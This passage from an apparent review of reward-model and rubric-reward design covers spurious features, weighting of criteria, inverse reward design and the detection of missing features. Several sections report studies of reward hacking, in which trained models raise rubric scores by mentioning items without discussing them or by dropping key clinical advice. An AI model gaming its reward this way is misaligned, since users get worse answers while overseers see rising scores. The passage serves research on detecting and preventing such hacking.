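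Other results on sycophancy are better, probably because the word covers several faults. In the legal answers that Liu, Bo and colleagues tested, the sycophantic version agreed with the user too much or left out caveats. Editing raised the good answer's win rate on these pairs from 77% to 90% across the eight models. A missing caveat can be spotted from the text alone, whereas spotting a false statement takes knowledge of the subject.

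The second resistant fault is a bias toward the writing style of particular language models. Scores correlated only about .1 on average with how typical an answer was of a given model, but for some models the correlation reached .2 to .4. Fein and colleagues expect this bias to be hard to remove because style is mixed up with content and can affect the score in several ways.

### When the data never separates two features

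Preference data can produce a failure like the one in the refit with cars and trucks. Suppose every helpful answer in the training pairs is also confident, and every unhelpful one is hesitant. A reward model can then predict every choice from confidence alone. Researchers call it causal confusion when a model learns to reward something that accompanies the cause of people's choices, here confidence, instead of the cause itself, helpfulness.

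Adding more pairs in which helpfulness and confidence predict the same choice will not help. If the network has already learned to recognise helpfulness, perhaps from its earlier training on text, refitting the final layer on a few confident but unhelpful answers may be enough. If it hasn't, developers have to add such answers to the training data and retrain the earlier layers too. The image experiments suggest that a small share of exceptions can be enough, at least when the labels are reliable.

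### What averaging several reward models can do

Developers sometimes train several reward models and average their scores, or use the lowest one. Averaging reduces the errors that differ between models but not the errors they share. If the models' errors have a pairwise correlation of .5, averaging five models removes 40% of the error variance, and averaging more models cannot remove more than 50%. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found that combining reward models reduces reward hacking but does not eliminate it (*Helping or Herding?*, 2023).

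The biases that Fein and colleagues measured suggest that averaging the five reward models would reduce some faults but not others. The older model favoured long answers and several newer ones penalised them, so their errors on length would partly cancel. But all five favoured confident wrong answers over hesitant wrong ones and, to some extent, favoured answers that agreed with mistaken users, so no average of the five would remove those two faults.

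Models built on the same language model may share even more. Sun and colleagues identified formatting features in one reward model and switched off the same features in five others with the same base. All five got 1 to 28 points better at rejecting well-formatted wrong answers. However, accuracy on easy pairs fell sharply, which suggests that the models share the features but weight them differently.

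An ensemble of reward models can reduce weight errors that arise by chance, much as unit weights beat the average random formula in Dawes's table. It can't supply a feature that all its members lack, and Fein and colleagues point out that it also can't remove a specific spurious feature.

### A rare answer with the highest score

An almost correct set of weights can still be dangerous if the answers that expose the error are rare. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, splits a learned reward into a true and a spurious part:

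r = αq + (1 − α)s

Here q is the probability that an answer is truly acceptable, s is a spurious feature, and α is the weight on the true part. In his example, α is 0.6 and the language model has three possible answers.

| Answer | Initial probability | True acceptability q | Spurious feature s | Reward r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | .49 | .9 | .2 | .62 |
| Mediocre | .49 | .6 | .3 | .48 |
| Rare | .02 | .4 | 1.0 | .64 |

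The rare answer is the worst of the three but has the highest reward. It makes up only 2% of the model's answers, so the reward looks excellent before training and has a .88 correlation with true acceptability.

Training usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. With a penalty of strength λ, the optimal model multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/λ), where r is the answer's reward, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Training with a smaller λ therefore optimises the reward more strongly.

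| λ | Share of rare answer | Average true acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 2% | .74 |
| .05 | 5% | .86 |
| .01 | 23% | .78 |
| .005 | 69% | .55 |
| Approaching 0 | 100% | .40 |

Moderate training helps because it replaces mediocre answers with the best one. Acceptability drops below its starting level only when λ is under about .008. Gans gives the starting value and the limit. The values between them show that a developer who stopped at λ = .05 would see only improvement.

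This is a small weight error, since raising α from .60 to .62 ranks the best answer first again. But it is hard to detect when people compare random pairs of the original model's answers, because only about 2% of those pairs contain both the rare answer and the best one. Once training has made the rare answer common, new comparisons would reveal the error quickly. Fixing it requires new data but no change to the features.

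The example assumes that the spurious part, s, cannot go above 1. If s could be a hundred times larger in some strange answer, even a tiny weight on it would outweigh everything else, as the earlier bound on regret implies. Kwa and colleagues looked for such extremes in two open reward models. The scores of 16,000 answers written by a language model were roughly normally distributed, with no sign of unusually frequent extremes. An automated search for high-scoring text found nothing more than about 2 points above the average. Both models are old and small, and a roughly normal distribution of scores is only indirect evidence about the errors.

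### Choosing a repair

Length bias, formatting bias and the penalty on expressions of uncertainty are the best candidates for a refit, because the network already represents the relevant features and edits to the last layer reduce their influence with little downside. But a refit needs a reliable judge of quality. If the people who label the clean pairs also overvalue lists, the refitted model will keep that bias.

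It also helps to measure a bias before correcting it. Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained their reward models on pairs in which the worse answer had one of the unwanted features added. Conflicts with human judgment fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon. They rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for agreement, because the original models had not favoured those two features more than people do. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a way to automate the search for such biases. A language model proposes explanations for a reward model's choices, and developers use the ones unrelated to quality to create new training pairs.

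New data is needed when the training pairs never separate two features or when the revealing answers are rare. The most useful pairs come from the model being trained, because they contain whatever it has learned to exploit. If refitting on these pairs fails, the next step is to retrain the earlier layers on them.

Some faults will remain even then, because the reward model's only inputs are the prompt and the answer. A legal answer may cite a case that does not exist, and code in an answer may fail when run. A large network will have learned to identify some real cases and some bugs, but for the rest, preference data can only train it on what invented citations and broken code tend to look like. Developers can add the missing feature by looking up the case or running the code and giving the result to the reward model as another input.

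## Rubric rewards and the value of fitted weights

A rubric reward consists of written criteria, so researchers can repeat Dawes's comparison on it directly. They can keep the criteria fixed and use equal weights, weights set by hand, or weights fitted to human preferences, or they can let the judge decide how to weigh the criteria.

Some earlier systems fitted weights to named features. In the compositional preference models of Go and colleagues (2023), a language model scores an answer on features such as readability, and a logistic regression on preferences sets the weights. The rule-based rewards of Mu and colleagues (2024) work similarly for safety. A language model checks properties of an answer, such as whether a refusal lectures the user, and a sum of the results, with fitted weights, forms part of the reward. Some multi-objective reward models from the same period predict ratings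 on several qualities and use a second network to choose the weights for each prompt.

### From criteria to a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, describe the basic procedure:

1. A language model reads a question and a reference answer and writes 7 to 20 criteria. It labels each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall, meaning a mistake to avoid.
2. The model in training writes 16 answers to the question.
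3. A judge checks every answer against every criterion, and a weighted sum turns the verdicts into a reward. The weights are 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls. In another version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives a single rating from 1 to 10.
4. Training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely.

One of their questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with dangerously acidic blood in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer is to start with about 150. The table applies a shortened version of their rubric to two made-up answers. One gives the safe dose with a brief explanation, and the other shows the whole calculation and recommends giving all 780 units.

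| Criterion | Weight | Short, safe answer | Detailed, dangerous answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Recommends about 150 units | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Explains why to give only part at first | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Shows the steps | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Uses the patient's data | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Interprets the key blood value | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| Mentions the risk of correcting too fast | 0.9 | Yes | No |
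| **Reward with these weights** | | **.49** | **.51** |
| **Reward with equal weights** | | **.43** | **.57** |

The dangerous answer gets the higher reward with both equal and hand-set weights. Doubling the weight on the dose would reverse the order, giving the safer answer .57 against .43, but the hand-set weights are too close to equal to do this. Such near-equal weights are typical of the method. In the medical training set, 31% of the criteria are essential, 34% important, 22% optional and 13% pitfalls, which gives a v² of about .13. By Rozeboom's formula, equally weighted scores would correlate about .94 with the hand-weighted ones even if the criteria were unrelated and their verdicts equally variable. Experiments that compare these two sets of weights should therefore find only small differences.

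### Weights for judging answers

The test closest to Dawes's studies measures how often a rubric gives the higher score to the answer people preferred, with no training involved. Fitted weights clearly helped in *EcomWriteBench* (2026), a benchmark of writing tasks for online shops. Equal weights agreed with human preferences on 82.5% of held-out pairs. Weights fitted separately for each task improved agreement by 6.4 percentage points over equal weights and by 3.8 points over a single set fitted for all tasks.

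*JudgeProfile* (2026) compares fitted weights with leaving the weighing to the judge. With the same six attributes, the fitted weights did 1.8 to 2.8 points better for three judging models. They were fitted on a median of 2,131 training pairs per data source, or about 355 per attribute, far more than the 15 or 20 in Dawes's rule of thumb. These results agree with the earlier analysis, in which regression does better when data are plentiful and the true weights differ.

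Developers often have no such data. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, therefore tried weights that need no human labels. One set comes from a language model, and another reduces the influence of criteria whose verdicts tend to agree. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) gives, as one of its main arguments against equal weights, that they count overlapping criteria several times.

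Shen and colleagues also varied the criteria. If more than two of eight sample answers meet a criterion, their refinement method splits it into narrower ones. The method also removes duplicates and criteria that favour a weak model's answers over a strong model's. The table shows accuracy on JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs, and PPE, a collection of preferences from a public comparison site.

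| Criteria and weights | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama 3.1, JudgeBench | Llama 3.1, PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 55.6% | 67.1% | 57.4% | 66.9% |
| Written from the question alone | 42.9% | 55.2% | 41.5% | 56.7% |
| Written with sample answers | 66.8% | 64.7% | 56.0% | 65.9% |
| Refined, equal weights | 70.0% | 71.2% | 61.1% | 68.2% |
| Refined, weights from a language model | 72.4% | 72.6% | 63.5% | 69.7% |
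| Refined, weights adjusted for overlap | 73.3% | 73.7% | 64.8% | 70.9% |

Showing sample answers to the model that wrote the criteria added 9 to 24 points. Criteria written without sample answers were worse than no rubric. Once the criteria were reasonable, the gap between the gains from better features and better weights narrowed. Refining the criteria added 2.3 to 6.5 points with equal weights, and the best weights then added 2.5 to 3.7. The GPT-4o test on JudgeBench had only 350 pairs, so the gain from weighting there was about 12 pairs.

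That gain also may not carry over to other rubrics. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) applied the same overlap adjustment to its own criteria, using identical verdicts for every weighting scheme, and found no consistent improvement.

As on McClelland's frontiers, weights affect which of two answers is preferred only when each answer does better than the other on at least one criterion. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) separates comparisons with this kind of conflict from those without it. It scores a comparison with a conflict only if every set of weights in an agreed range favours the same answer. The error rate was 0.9% for comparisons without a conflict and 3.9% for the scored comparisons with one.

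### Weights for training

Gunjal and colleagues found no benefit from using importance labels in training. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with and without the labels and tested it on 1,000 prompts from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. The model scored 37.2% with the labels and 38.8% without them.

Other comparisons of weights also found small differences. *RUBAS* (2026) trained three models to act safely as agents, using either one fixed set of weights or weights that the judge wrote for each task. Safety scores were 0.1 to 3.0 points higher with fixed weights, and usefulness was almost the same. In *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026), giving mandatory rules and recommended principles different weights was only slightly better than weighting them equally. Reweighting the clinical rubric in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* changed the score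 on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 25.3, well within the variation between runs.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) came close to repeating Dawes's experiment with random weights. At each training step, they removed a random share of the criteria, setting those weights to zero until the next draw. They then graded the answers with a stronger judge not used in training. For an 8-billion-parameter model, removing about half the criteria at each step raised the average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% on difficult medical questions and from 50.4% to 57.4% on science questions. On the medical questions, removing 20% to 50% did not lower the score, but removing 60% lowered it by half a point.

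Yang and colleagues think randomly removing criteria helps because the model can no longer rely on one trick to satisfy the same criterion at every step. Dawes's random weights did well for a different reason, since nothing in his studies was trying to exploit the formula. Yang and colleagues' experiment also doesn't show that permanently omitting a criterion is harmless, because a criterion removed at one step returns later.

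### Weights that change during training

A criterion has no effect on training if every answer in a group meets it or every answer fails it, as with correctness in Verma's search agent. Some methods therefore move weight towards the criteria a model can still learn from, so the weights reflect both how important each criterion is and how much the model can still improve on it.

*CompoWorld* (2026) gives more weight to requirements that the model often fails. Its score started lower than with equal weights but reached .75 after about 110 steps, compared with .70 for equal weights. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) treats criteria like exam questions, estimating how difficult each one is and how well it separates answers. It scored 1.7 points higher than ordinary rubric training and 0.8 points higher than POW3R, which gives more weight to criteria on which the answers in a group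 score differently.

POW3R did worse in Yang and colleagues' test, where the stronger judge gave it 27.0%, compared with 28.2% for ordinary training. They say this happened because answers differ most on the criteria that the model is currently learning to game. These are single runs at default settings, but they suggest that reweighting can raise scores on the training rubric without improving the answers.

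*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) changed both the wording and the weights of its rubric during training. Freezing both lowered the score by 3.2 points on difficult HealthBench questions and by 4.4 on questions about dental X-rays. When only one was frozen, wording mattered more on the HealthBench questions and weights mattered more on the X-ray questions. Each configuration was run only once, so this pattern could be due to chance. Fan and Yoon also trained a new model using the finished rubric throughout. It scored 9.0 on the HealthBench questions, compared with 13.0 for the full method, 10.6 for ordinary training and 8.8 for the untrained model. The wording and weights that were best at the end of training were evidently not the best at the beginning.

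Even experts often get the order of a rubric's weights wrong, and the order mattered most in the earlier calculations. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) compared experts' weights with a panel's ratings of how necessary each criterion was. The average rank correlation was about .2, and it was negative in 10 of 48 rubrics. Equal weights would have been closer to the panel's ratings in those ten.

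### Changing the criteria

Gunjal and colleagues tested several changes to the criteria. Keeping only the essential ones, which removes most of the list, lowered the HealthBench score from 37.2% to 34.9%. Removing the pitfall criteria made no difference, possibly because it is hard for a language model to predict which mistakes another model will make.

How the criteria were written mattered more. A model trained on criteria generated by a language model scored 35.9% when the generator had seen reference answers and 32.0% when it had not. Criteria written by physicians gave 34.8%, so experts had no clear advantage over a language model that had seen reference answers. A fixed list of general criteria, such as being concise and correct, did worse than criteria written for each question.

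On this benchmark, removing the labels unexpectedly raised the score by 1.6 points. Removing all but the essential criteria lowered it by 2.3 points, and withholding the reference answers lowered it by 3.9. The criteria seem to matter more than the labels, but the differences are too small to settle the question.

Designers can also add criteria as new faults appear. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) points out that rubrics mostly list what an answer should contain. In its example, the rubric for a question about testing for carbon dioxide rewards saying that limewater turns milky, so an answer that adds an irrelevant fact about solubility still gets full marks. The paper's method compares pairs of answers during training and writes new criteria for errors and useful qualities that the rubric doesn't cover.

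### Criteria, weights and formula in one experiment

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this method in *Eat Your Precision*, along with a change of weights and a new reward formula. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical questions and had GPT-5.4 compare its answers with the untrained model's, without seeing a rubric. Ordinary training made the answers nearly four times as long, and GPT-5.4 preferred them only 3.1% of the time.

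In their own formula, an answer's precision is the share of its sentences that are both correct and necessary. The reward is the harmonic mean of precision and the usual rubric score, so it is high only if both are high. In the table, the win rate is how often the judge preferred the trained model's answer.

| Reward | Win rate, training domain | Win rate, HealthBench | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
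| Ordinary rubric | 3.1% | 7.1% | 25.5% |
| More weight on things to avoid | 8.5% | 6.3% | 24.2% |
| Two general criteria added: correct and necessary | 4.3% | 18.5% | 27.6% |
| New criteria added throughout training | 10.6% | 22.1% | 26.8% |
| Precision, simple version | 44.0% | 63.4% | 47.7% |
| Precision, full version | 68.0% | 74.1% | 53.2% |

Adding criteria helped more than reweighting on HealthBench, but the two helped by similar amounts in the training domain. The new formula had a much larger effect than either.

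The third and fifth rows target the same two qualities but have very different results. In the third, the judge gives one verdict on each quality for the whole answer. A typical rubric in this collection has about 26 criteria, so at average weights these two would make up about 7% of the reward. In the fifth, the judge checks every sentence, and the result counts as much as the entire rubric. The two rows therefore differ in the measurement, the weight and the combination rule.

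The combination rule is probably not the main reason for the gain. When Ryu and colleagues replaced the harmonic mean with a plain average, precision rose slightly further, to 55.3%, but coverage of the rubric fell from 32.5% to 26.2%. A plain average is a weighted sum, so a weighted sum can work well if it gives a large weight to a good measure of precision. Giving the two whole-answer criteria half the total weight would show how much of the gain comes from weight alone.

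### Reward hacking with correct verdicts

Rubric rewards can fail because the judge makes mistakes or because the rubric rewards the wrong things. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separated these causes by comparing the training judge with a panel of three stronger models. With a weak training judge, the reward kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. In medicine, the share of newly earned credit that the whole panel rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With a strong training judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

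The strong judge did not solve the whole problem. Panel members who used the rubric preferred the model trained with that judge to the original on 85.8% of medical prompts, but without the rubric, the same panel preferred the original on 78.4%. On scales from 1 to 7, completeness rose by 1.1 points after training, while factual correctness fell by 0.9 and conciseness by 2.9.

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect the content of the rubrics. About 90% of the total weight rewarded answers for including something, and less than 9% depended on whether claims were true or unwanted content was absent. The weights could be wrong, since some of the needed criteria exist but count for little. Criteria could also be missing, since nobody can list every way an answer might mislead or ramble. Ryu and colleagues' second row directly tests whether the weights are at fault, and the extra weight barely helped.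 This result is not conclusive, because a language model chose the increases and they may have been too small.

An early version of checklist training probably also left out criteria it needed. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) describes models that sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer itself. According to Ryu and colleagues, the developers responded by adding general criteria against excessive and off-topic content.

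*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the misalignment to the weighted sum. Before any training, the researchers edited a model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. Mentioning a rubric item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. A model could therefore increase its reward by leaving out that advice and mentioning more items.

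The researchers grouped the criteria and rewarded a response only if it met every criterion in a group, which removed the gain from mentioning items. Deleting the key advice still lowered the score by only 0.8 points, so the rubric or the judge barely accounted for it. The researchers then rewrote each group as one description and added a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's reward. After this change, the same deletion lowered the score by 2.2 points.

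In training, grouping raised the score on the physicians' criteria to 34.9, the partial recovery described in the first section. The full method reached 36.8, or 34.5 without the cancelling conditions. Letting the judge rate the whole original rubric at once gave 36.7. The combination rule therefore mattered much more than the reweighting tested, and more than the added conditions. In science, grouping the original criteria recovered at most 3.2 points, while the rewritten groups recovered 7.5, which suggests that the wording was a larger part of the problem there.

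### Errors in the judge's verdicts

Dawes could treat a student's test score as given, but a rubric's features are a language model's judgments. Fan and Yoon tested how far these judgments depend on what an answer contains. They took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion and deleted everything the criterion required. One training judge still gave credit in 82% of cases, and another in 70%. In one example, a rubric required the model to ask for the patient's location, and the judge gave credit for a remark that guidelines vary by region.

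Changing the weight cannot fix that criterion, because a larger weight would only increase the reward for the same empty remark. This is a feature error, a poor measure of the right thing. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, reproduced reward hacking by giving a judge known biases, so errors in the judge's verdicts can be enough to cause it.

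Giving criteria equal weight can also make rankings less accurate when the judge makes errors. Fan and colleagues used correct labels to rescale a judge's scores so that every criterion had the same effective weight. The share of answer groups ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one data set and from 14.9% to 12.4% on another, even though the target was the number of criteria met, which counts each criterion equally. Part of the reason is that the judge separates good and bad answers only weakly on some criteria, and stretching those scores also magnifies their errors. The best weight for a criterion therefore depends on both how much it matters and how reliably the judge can check it.

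The benchmarks have similar problems. Many of the training comparisons above use rubric scores, which can rise as answers get worse. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the score on HealthBench's ordinary criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1 while the score on the physicians' separate criteria fell by half. Gunjal and colleagues used the ordinary HealthBench score in their tests of labels and criteria, so they could have missed such a decline.

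Judges without a rubric don't always agree either. When two language models compared science answers from before and after rubric training, one preferred the earlier answers in 1% of pairs and the other in 90%. The differences between weighting schemes in training were mostly 3 points or less, so the choice of judge could easily determine which scheme appears better.

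## Where to spend effort in designing and checking a reward

A team with a week to check a reward function has to decide what to look at first. Expected regret, the frequency of a fault times its cost, isn't quite enough for this, because a fault that reviewers catch before training does no harm. The quantity that matters is

expected harm = how often the error occurs × what it costs × how often review misses it

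Suppose the recommender's team worries about two errors: giving ad revenue three times its proper weight, and leaving out community well-being. The frequencies and miss rates in the table are assumptions. The frequencies are close to those in two earlier studies, where 53% of Booth and colleagues' experts chose weights that failed in some layouts and 35% of Bond and colleagues' executives left out their most important objective. The miss rates are based on the assumption that a reviewer is more likely to question a doubtful weight than to notice a missing feature. The costs come from the two versions of the recommender.

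| | Occurs | Review misses | Cost, plain sum | Expected harm | Cost, diminishing returns | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ad revenue weighted 3:1 | 50% | 40% | 13% | 2.6% | 12% | 2.4% |
| Well-being left out | 35% | 80% | 13% | 3.6% | 82% | 23% |

The simple calculation treats both errors as equally harmful, so their order depends on how often each occurs and how often review catches it. A small change in the assumptions reverses that order. If review missed 60% of the weight errors, their expected harm would be 3.9%. The miss rates are the least certain numbers here, because Pan and colleagues' detection scores for each type of error come from very few networks.

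With diminishing returns, the omission does more expected harm than the weight error at any plausible rates of occurrence and detection. Even if every reward had the weight error and no reviewer ever caught it, the expected harm would be 12%, about half that of the omission. A near-zero weight should be treated as an omission, because cutting well-being's weight to a hundredth causes a 58% loss. The team should therefore ask early on whether any feature could fall to a disastrous level if the system stopped optimizing for it.

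The error with the most expected harm isn't always the best one to work on first, because checks take different amounts of time. In the plain sum, halving the miss rate saves 1.8 points for omissions and 1.3 for weights, so a quick check of the weights should come before a slow search for missing features. With diminishing returns, it saves 11.5 points for omissions and 1.2 for weights, so the search for features should come first unless it takes more than nine times as long as the check of the weights.

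### Checking the weights

Checking the sign of each feature's weight comes first because a wrong sign does the most damage. For each feature, the team can describe two behaviours that differ only in that feature and ask people which is better. Asking this at both low and high values of the feature also shows whether people prefer a value in the middle.

The next step is to confirm the order of the features. People should compare the value of moving each feature from its worst realistic level to its best, since asking how important a feature is in general ignores its range. The exchange rates between features are also worth checking, because the driving rewards that Knox and colleagues studied look reasonable until someone calculates how many crashes they allow per successful trip.

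Since nobody knows the true weights, the team can then list several plausible sets, find the behaviour that each would select, and score that behaviour as if each of the other sets were the true one. Suppose the recommender's designers agree that well-being matters most, followed by engagement quality, diversity and ad revenue, but don't agree by how much. With the original limit on the sum of squares, the shares of attainable reward are as follows.

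| Weights used in training | True weights 1:1:1:1 | True weights 4:3:2:1 | True weights 8:4:2:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1:1:1 | 100% | 91% | 81% |
| 4:3:2:1 | 91% | 100% | 97% |
| 8:4:2:1 | 81% | 97% | 100% |

The middle set loses at most 9%, while either of the others could lose 19%.

A sweep can also show how little precision a decision needs. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) describes an assistant choosing among four flights, which cost $1, $2, $6 and $9 and take nine, five, two and one hours. The cheapest flight is best for a traveller who values an hour at less than 25 cents, the second up to $1.33, the third up to $3, and the fastest above that. The third flight is best whether the traveller values an hour at $2 or $1.80, so there is no need to work out which.

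Each new set of weights would normally need its own training run, but rescoring a trained policy takes much less compute. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, a policy's average reward is the same weighted sum of its average feature values, so the team can record those values once and apply any weights to them. Liu and colleagues rescored their trained policies this way on 1,000 sampled sets of weights for each assumed correlation with the proxy, and compared the average and spread of the results. They also calculated the worst plausible weights for each policy, which show the features on which it is most vulnerable.

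Rescoring can't reveal behaviour that none of the existing policies shows. The team still needs to train on a few very different sets of weights, with several runs each, because the weights also affect how well training works.

The team can stop refining the weights when all the plausible sets lead to the same behaviour, or when the largest loss in the table is smaller than the variation between training runs with identical weights. If large losses remain, the team needs to find out more about what people want, which it can't learn from further sweeps.

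### Checking the features

A sweep covers only the features on the list. To extend the list, the team can warn reviewers that most people omit about half of their own objectives, then have them review the list again category by category. Language models can suggest more features, and the unusual suggestions are worth attention. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process*, had a language model propose several rewards for each of 35 simulated robot tasks. Components that appeared in few proposals were often ones human designers had not used. Removing them from the reward for a robotic hand worsened its performance.

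Another check is to look for properties that change during training although the reward ignores them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem suggests why this should work, since an optimiser lowers omitted features to increase rewarded ones. The team can log as many unrewarded properties as it can easily measure, express each change relative to the property's normal variation, and show reviewers the largest changes. Reviewers then only have to judge whether a change is bad, without predicting what will go wrong. A log of contact forces would have shown that the robot was scratching a patient's itch with more than 3,000 newtons, even if nobody had thought of force as an objective. The log will still miss anything that nobody measures, so people also need to watch samples of the behaviour, especially the highest-scoring ones.

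The team can also add a candidate feature to the reward and see whether the selected behaviour changes. The recommender's original proxy produces a feed with 7.1 each of ad revenue and engagement quality and none of the other two attributes. Adding well-being with a weight of one changes this to 5.8 each of ad revenue, engagement quality and well-being, so the feature matters.

This test can mislead when a new feature nearly copies an existing one. If the team adds a count of long comments that closely tracks engagement quality, the feed shifts to 4.5 on ad revenue and 8.9 on engagement quality, but only because engagement now has twice the weight. Splitting the existing weight between the two engagement features would leave the feed unchanged. The team can then drop the new feature, at least until it uses the reward in a setting where the two features might no longer track each other.

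### Treating the reward as uncertain

Some errors will get through these checks. A system can limit the damage if it treats the written reward as evidence of what its designers want, which is the idea behind *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017). The method assumes that designers test a reward in particular settings and tend to choose one that works well there:

P(proxy | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true reward earned by optimising the proxy in the design setting)

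The number β expresses how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design on a simulated robot that crosses a grid to reach a target. The designer prefers dirt paths to grass and never thinks of lava. The design map contains no lava, so a true reward with a huge lava penalty leads to the same behaviour there as one with no penalty, and the written reward fits both equally well. On the test map, 5% of the squares are lava, and a robot that took the written reward literally would drive straight through them. The robot using inverse reward design sampled many possible true rewards, planned for the worst of them, and avoided the lava.

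The method also helped when the robot had no feature for lava and received only 50 raw measurements of each square. It did less well when the reward depended on a classifier that recognised only dirt, grass and targets and could mistake lava for a target.

Inverse reward design therefore helps with weights that the design setting never tested, and sometimes with features that nobody named. But it makes the robot cautious about everything new, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their robot would also avoid an unexpected pot of gold. The method also can't be expected to work if none of the rewards it considers is close to the true one.

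A different problem arises when two sources of information about the reward conflict. In an example from Krasheninnikov and colleagues, Alice says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. Bayes' rule normally requires multiplying the two likelihoods, but this works badly if both sources strongly favor particular rewards and at least one is wrong, because every possible reward is then very unlikely according to one of them.

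The basic version of Multitask Inverse Reward Design considers only rewards that lead to some mixture of the behaviours its two sources recommend. Optimising any of these rewards earns at least as much true reward, on average, as following the worse source. A broader version assumes that each feature's weight may be wrong independently in each source, so the true reward could take some weights from one source and some from the other. If the sources disagree on ten features, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible combinations of weights.

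The two versions can recommend opposite actions. In a simulated kitchen, one source gives cake 3 points and toast none, the other gives toast 3 and cake none, and both give pasta 1. Flour can be made into pasta or into dough for cake or toast, and neither step is reversible. The basic version makes dough, because pasta isn't the best choice under either source. The broader version keeps the flour, because both 3s might be wrong, which would make pasta the best choice. The broader version protects against more errors in the weights but gets less done. Neither version helps with a feature that both sources lack.

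More recent work on worst-case training has a similar trade-off. When Liu and colleagues scored their policies on true rewards with unseen features, the version trained against the worst weights on known features did worse. Their general version needs no list of features and hardly got worse. It penalises behaviour that differs from a trusted policy's, so it may discourage good new strategies as well as bad ones.

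### Noticing that a feature is missing

In regression, large errors can be a sign that a predictor is missing. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, developed a similar test for robots that learn from people. The robot has a list of features and considers many sets of weights, θ. It assumes that people tend to give demonstrations with a low cost, where cost is the negative of reward:

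P(demonstration | θ, β) ∝ exp(−β × cost of the demonstration under θ)

Here β measures how closely the person follows θ. At zero the person's behaviour is random, and at high values it is nearly perfect. Most methods fix β in advance, but Bobu and colleagues estimate it together with the weights. If some set of weights explains the demonstration well, the estimated β is high. If the person looks almost random under every set, they probably care about something that isn't on the list of features.

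Twelve people guided a robot arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot's features were efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. When people tried to keep the cup away from the laptop, ten of the 12 demonstrations gave the robot high confidence in the right weights. When they tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, a distance that was not among the features, the robot had low confidence in all weights.

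The test failed for some demonstrations when the person started in a different position, although the arm's route had the same start and end points. Some people who were keeping the arm away from their bodies then also kept it well away from the laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence that they cared about the laptop. A missing feature is therefore hard to detect when it correlates with a listed one. More varied demonstrations can help, because other people in the same test ignored the laptop and their demonstrations lowered the robot's confidence.

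In a second study, 12 participants pushed the robot arm to correct it while it worked. A robot that discounted corrections it could not explain had significantly lower regret than one that learned from all of them when the feature participants cared about was missing from its list, and the two did equally well when the feature was included. But detecting that a feature is missing doesn't supply it, so the robot still had no way to learn what people wanted.

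Someone then has to teach the missing feature. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) describes an earlier method in which a person moves a robot arm from places where the feature is strong to places where it is weak, such as from above a laptop to well away from it. A neural network learns the feature from a few such movements. The paper's own method instead uses changes people make to the robot's surroundings. The robot's motion stays the same, so only the object that moved can explain the feedback.

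*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) deals with features that are on the list but that people have taught badly. Its method checks how much each feature varies across demonstrations. Someone who cares about distance from a laptop will keep it fairly steady, so wide variation means either that the person doesn't care or that they weren't paying attention. The robot names the doubtful feature and asks for more demonstrations. In a study with 12 people, the demonstrations it asked for raised the reward by 2.1% of its full range, while demonstrations collected without an explanation lowered it by 1.8%.

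In their follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), people choose between two movements instead. The method discards what the robot had inferred about the doubtful features and selects pairs of movements that differ in them. In simulation, it did 13.0% better than standard questioning after five questions and 11.3% better after ten. In another 12-person study, both the better-aimed questions and an explanation of what to look at improved the learned reward.

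However, an instruction to consider only one feature doesn't show how much that feature matters relative to the others. In simulations with one badly taught feature, rewards learned from such answers improved at first, then got worse as the weight on that feature grew relative to the rest. One participant was unsure how much priority the feature should get. Both methods also start from a list of candidate features, so they address uncertainty about the weights but can't discover features missing from the list.

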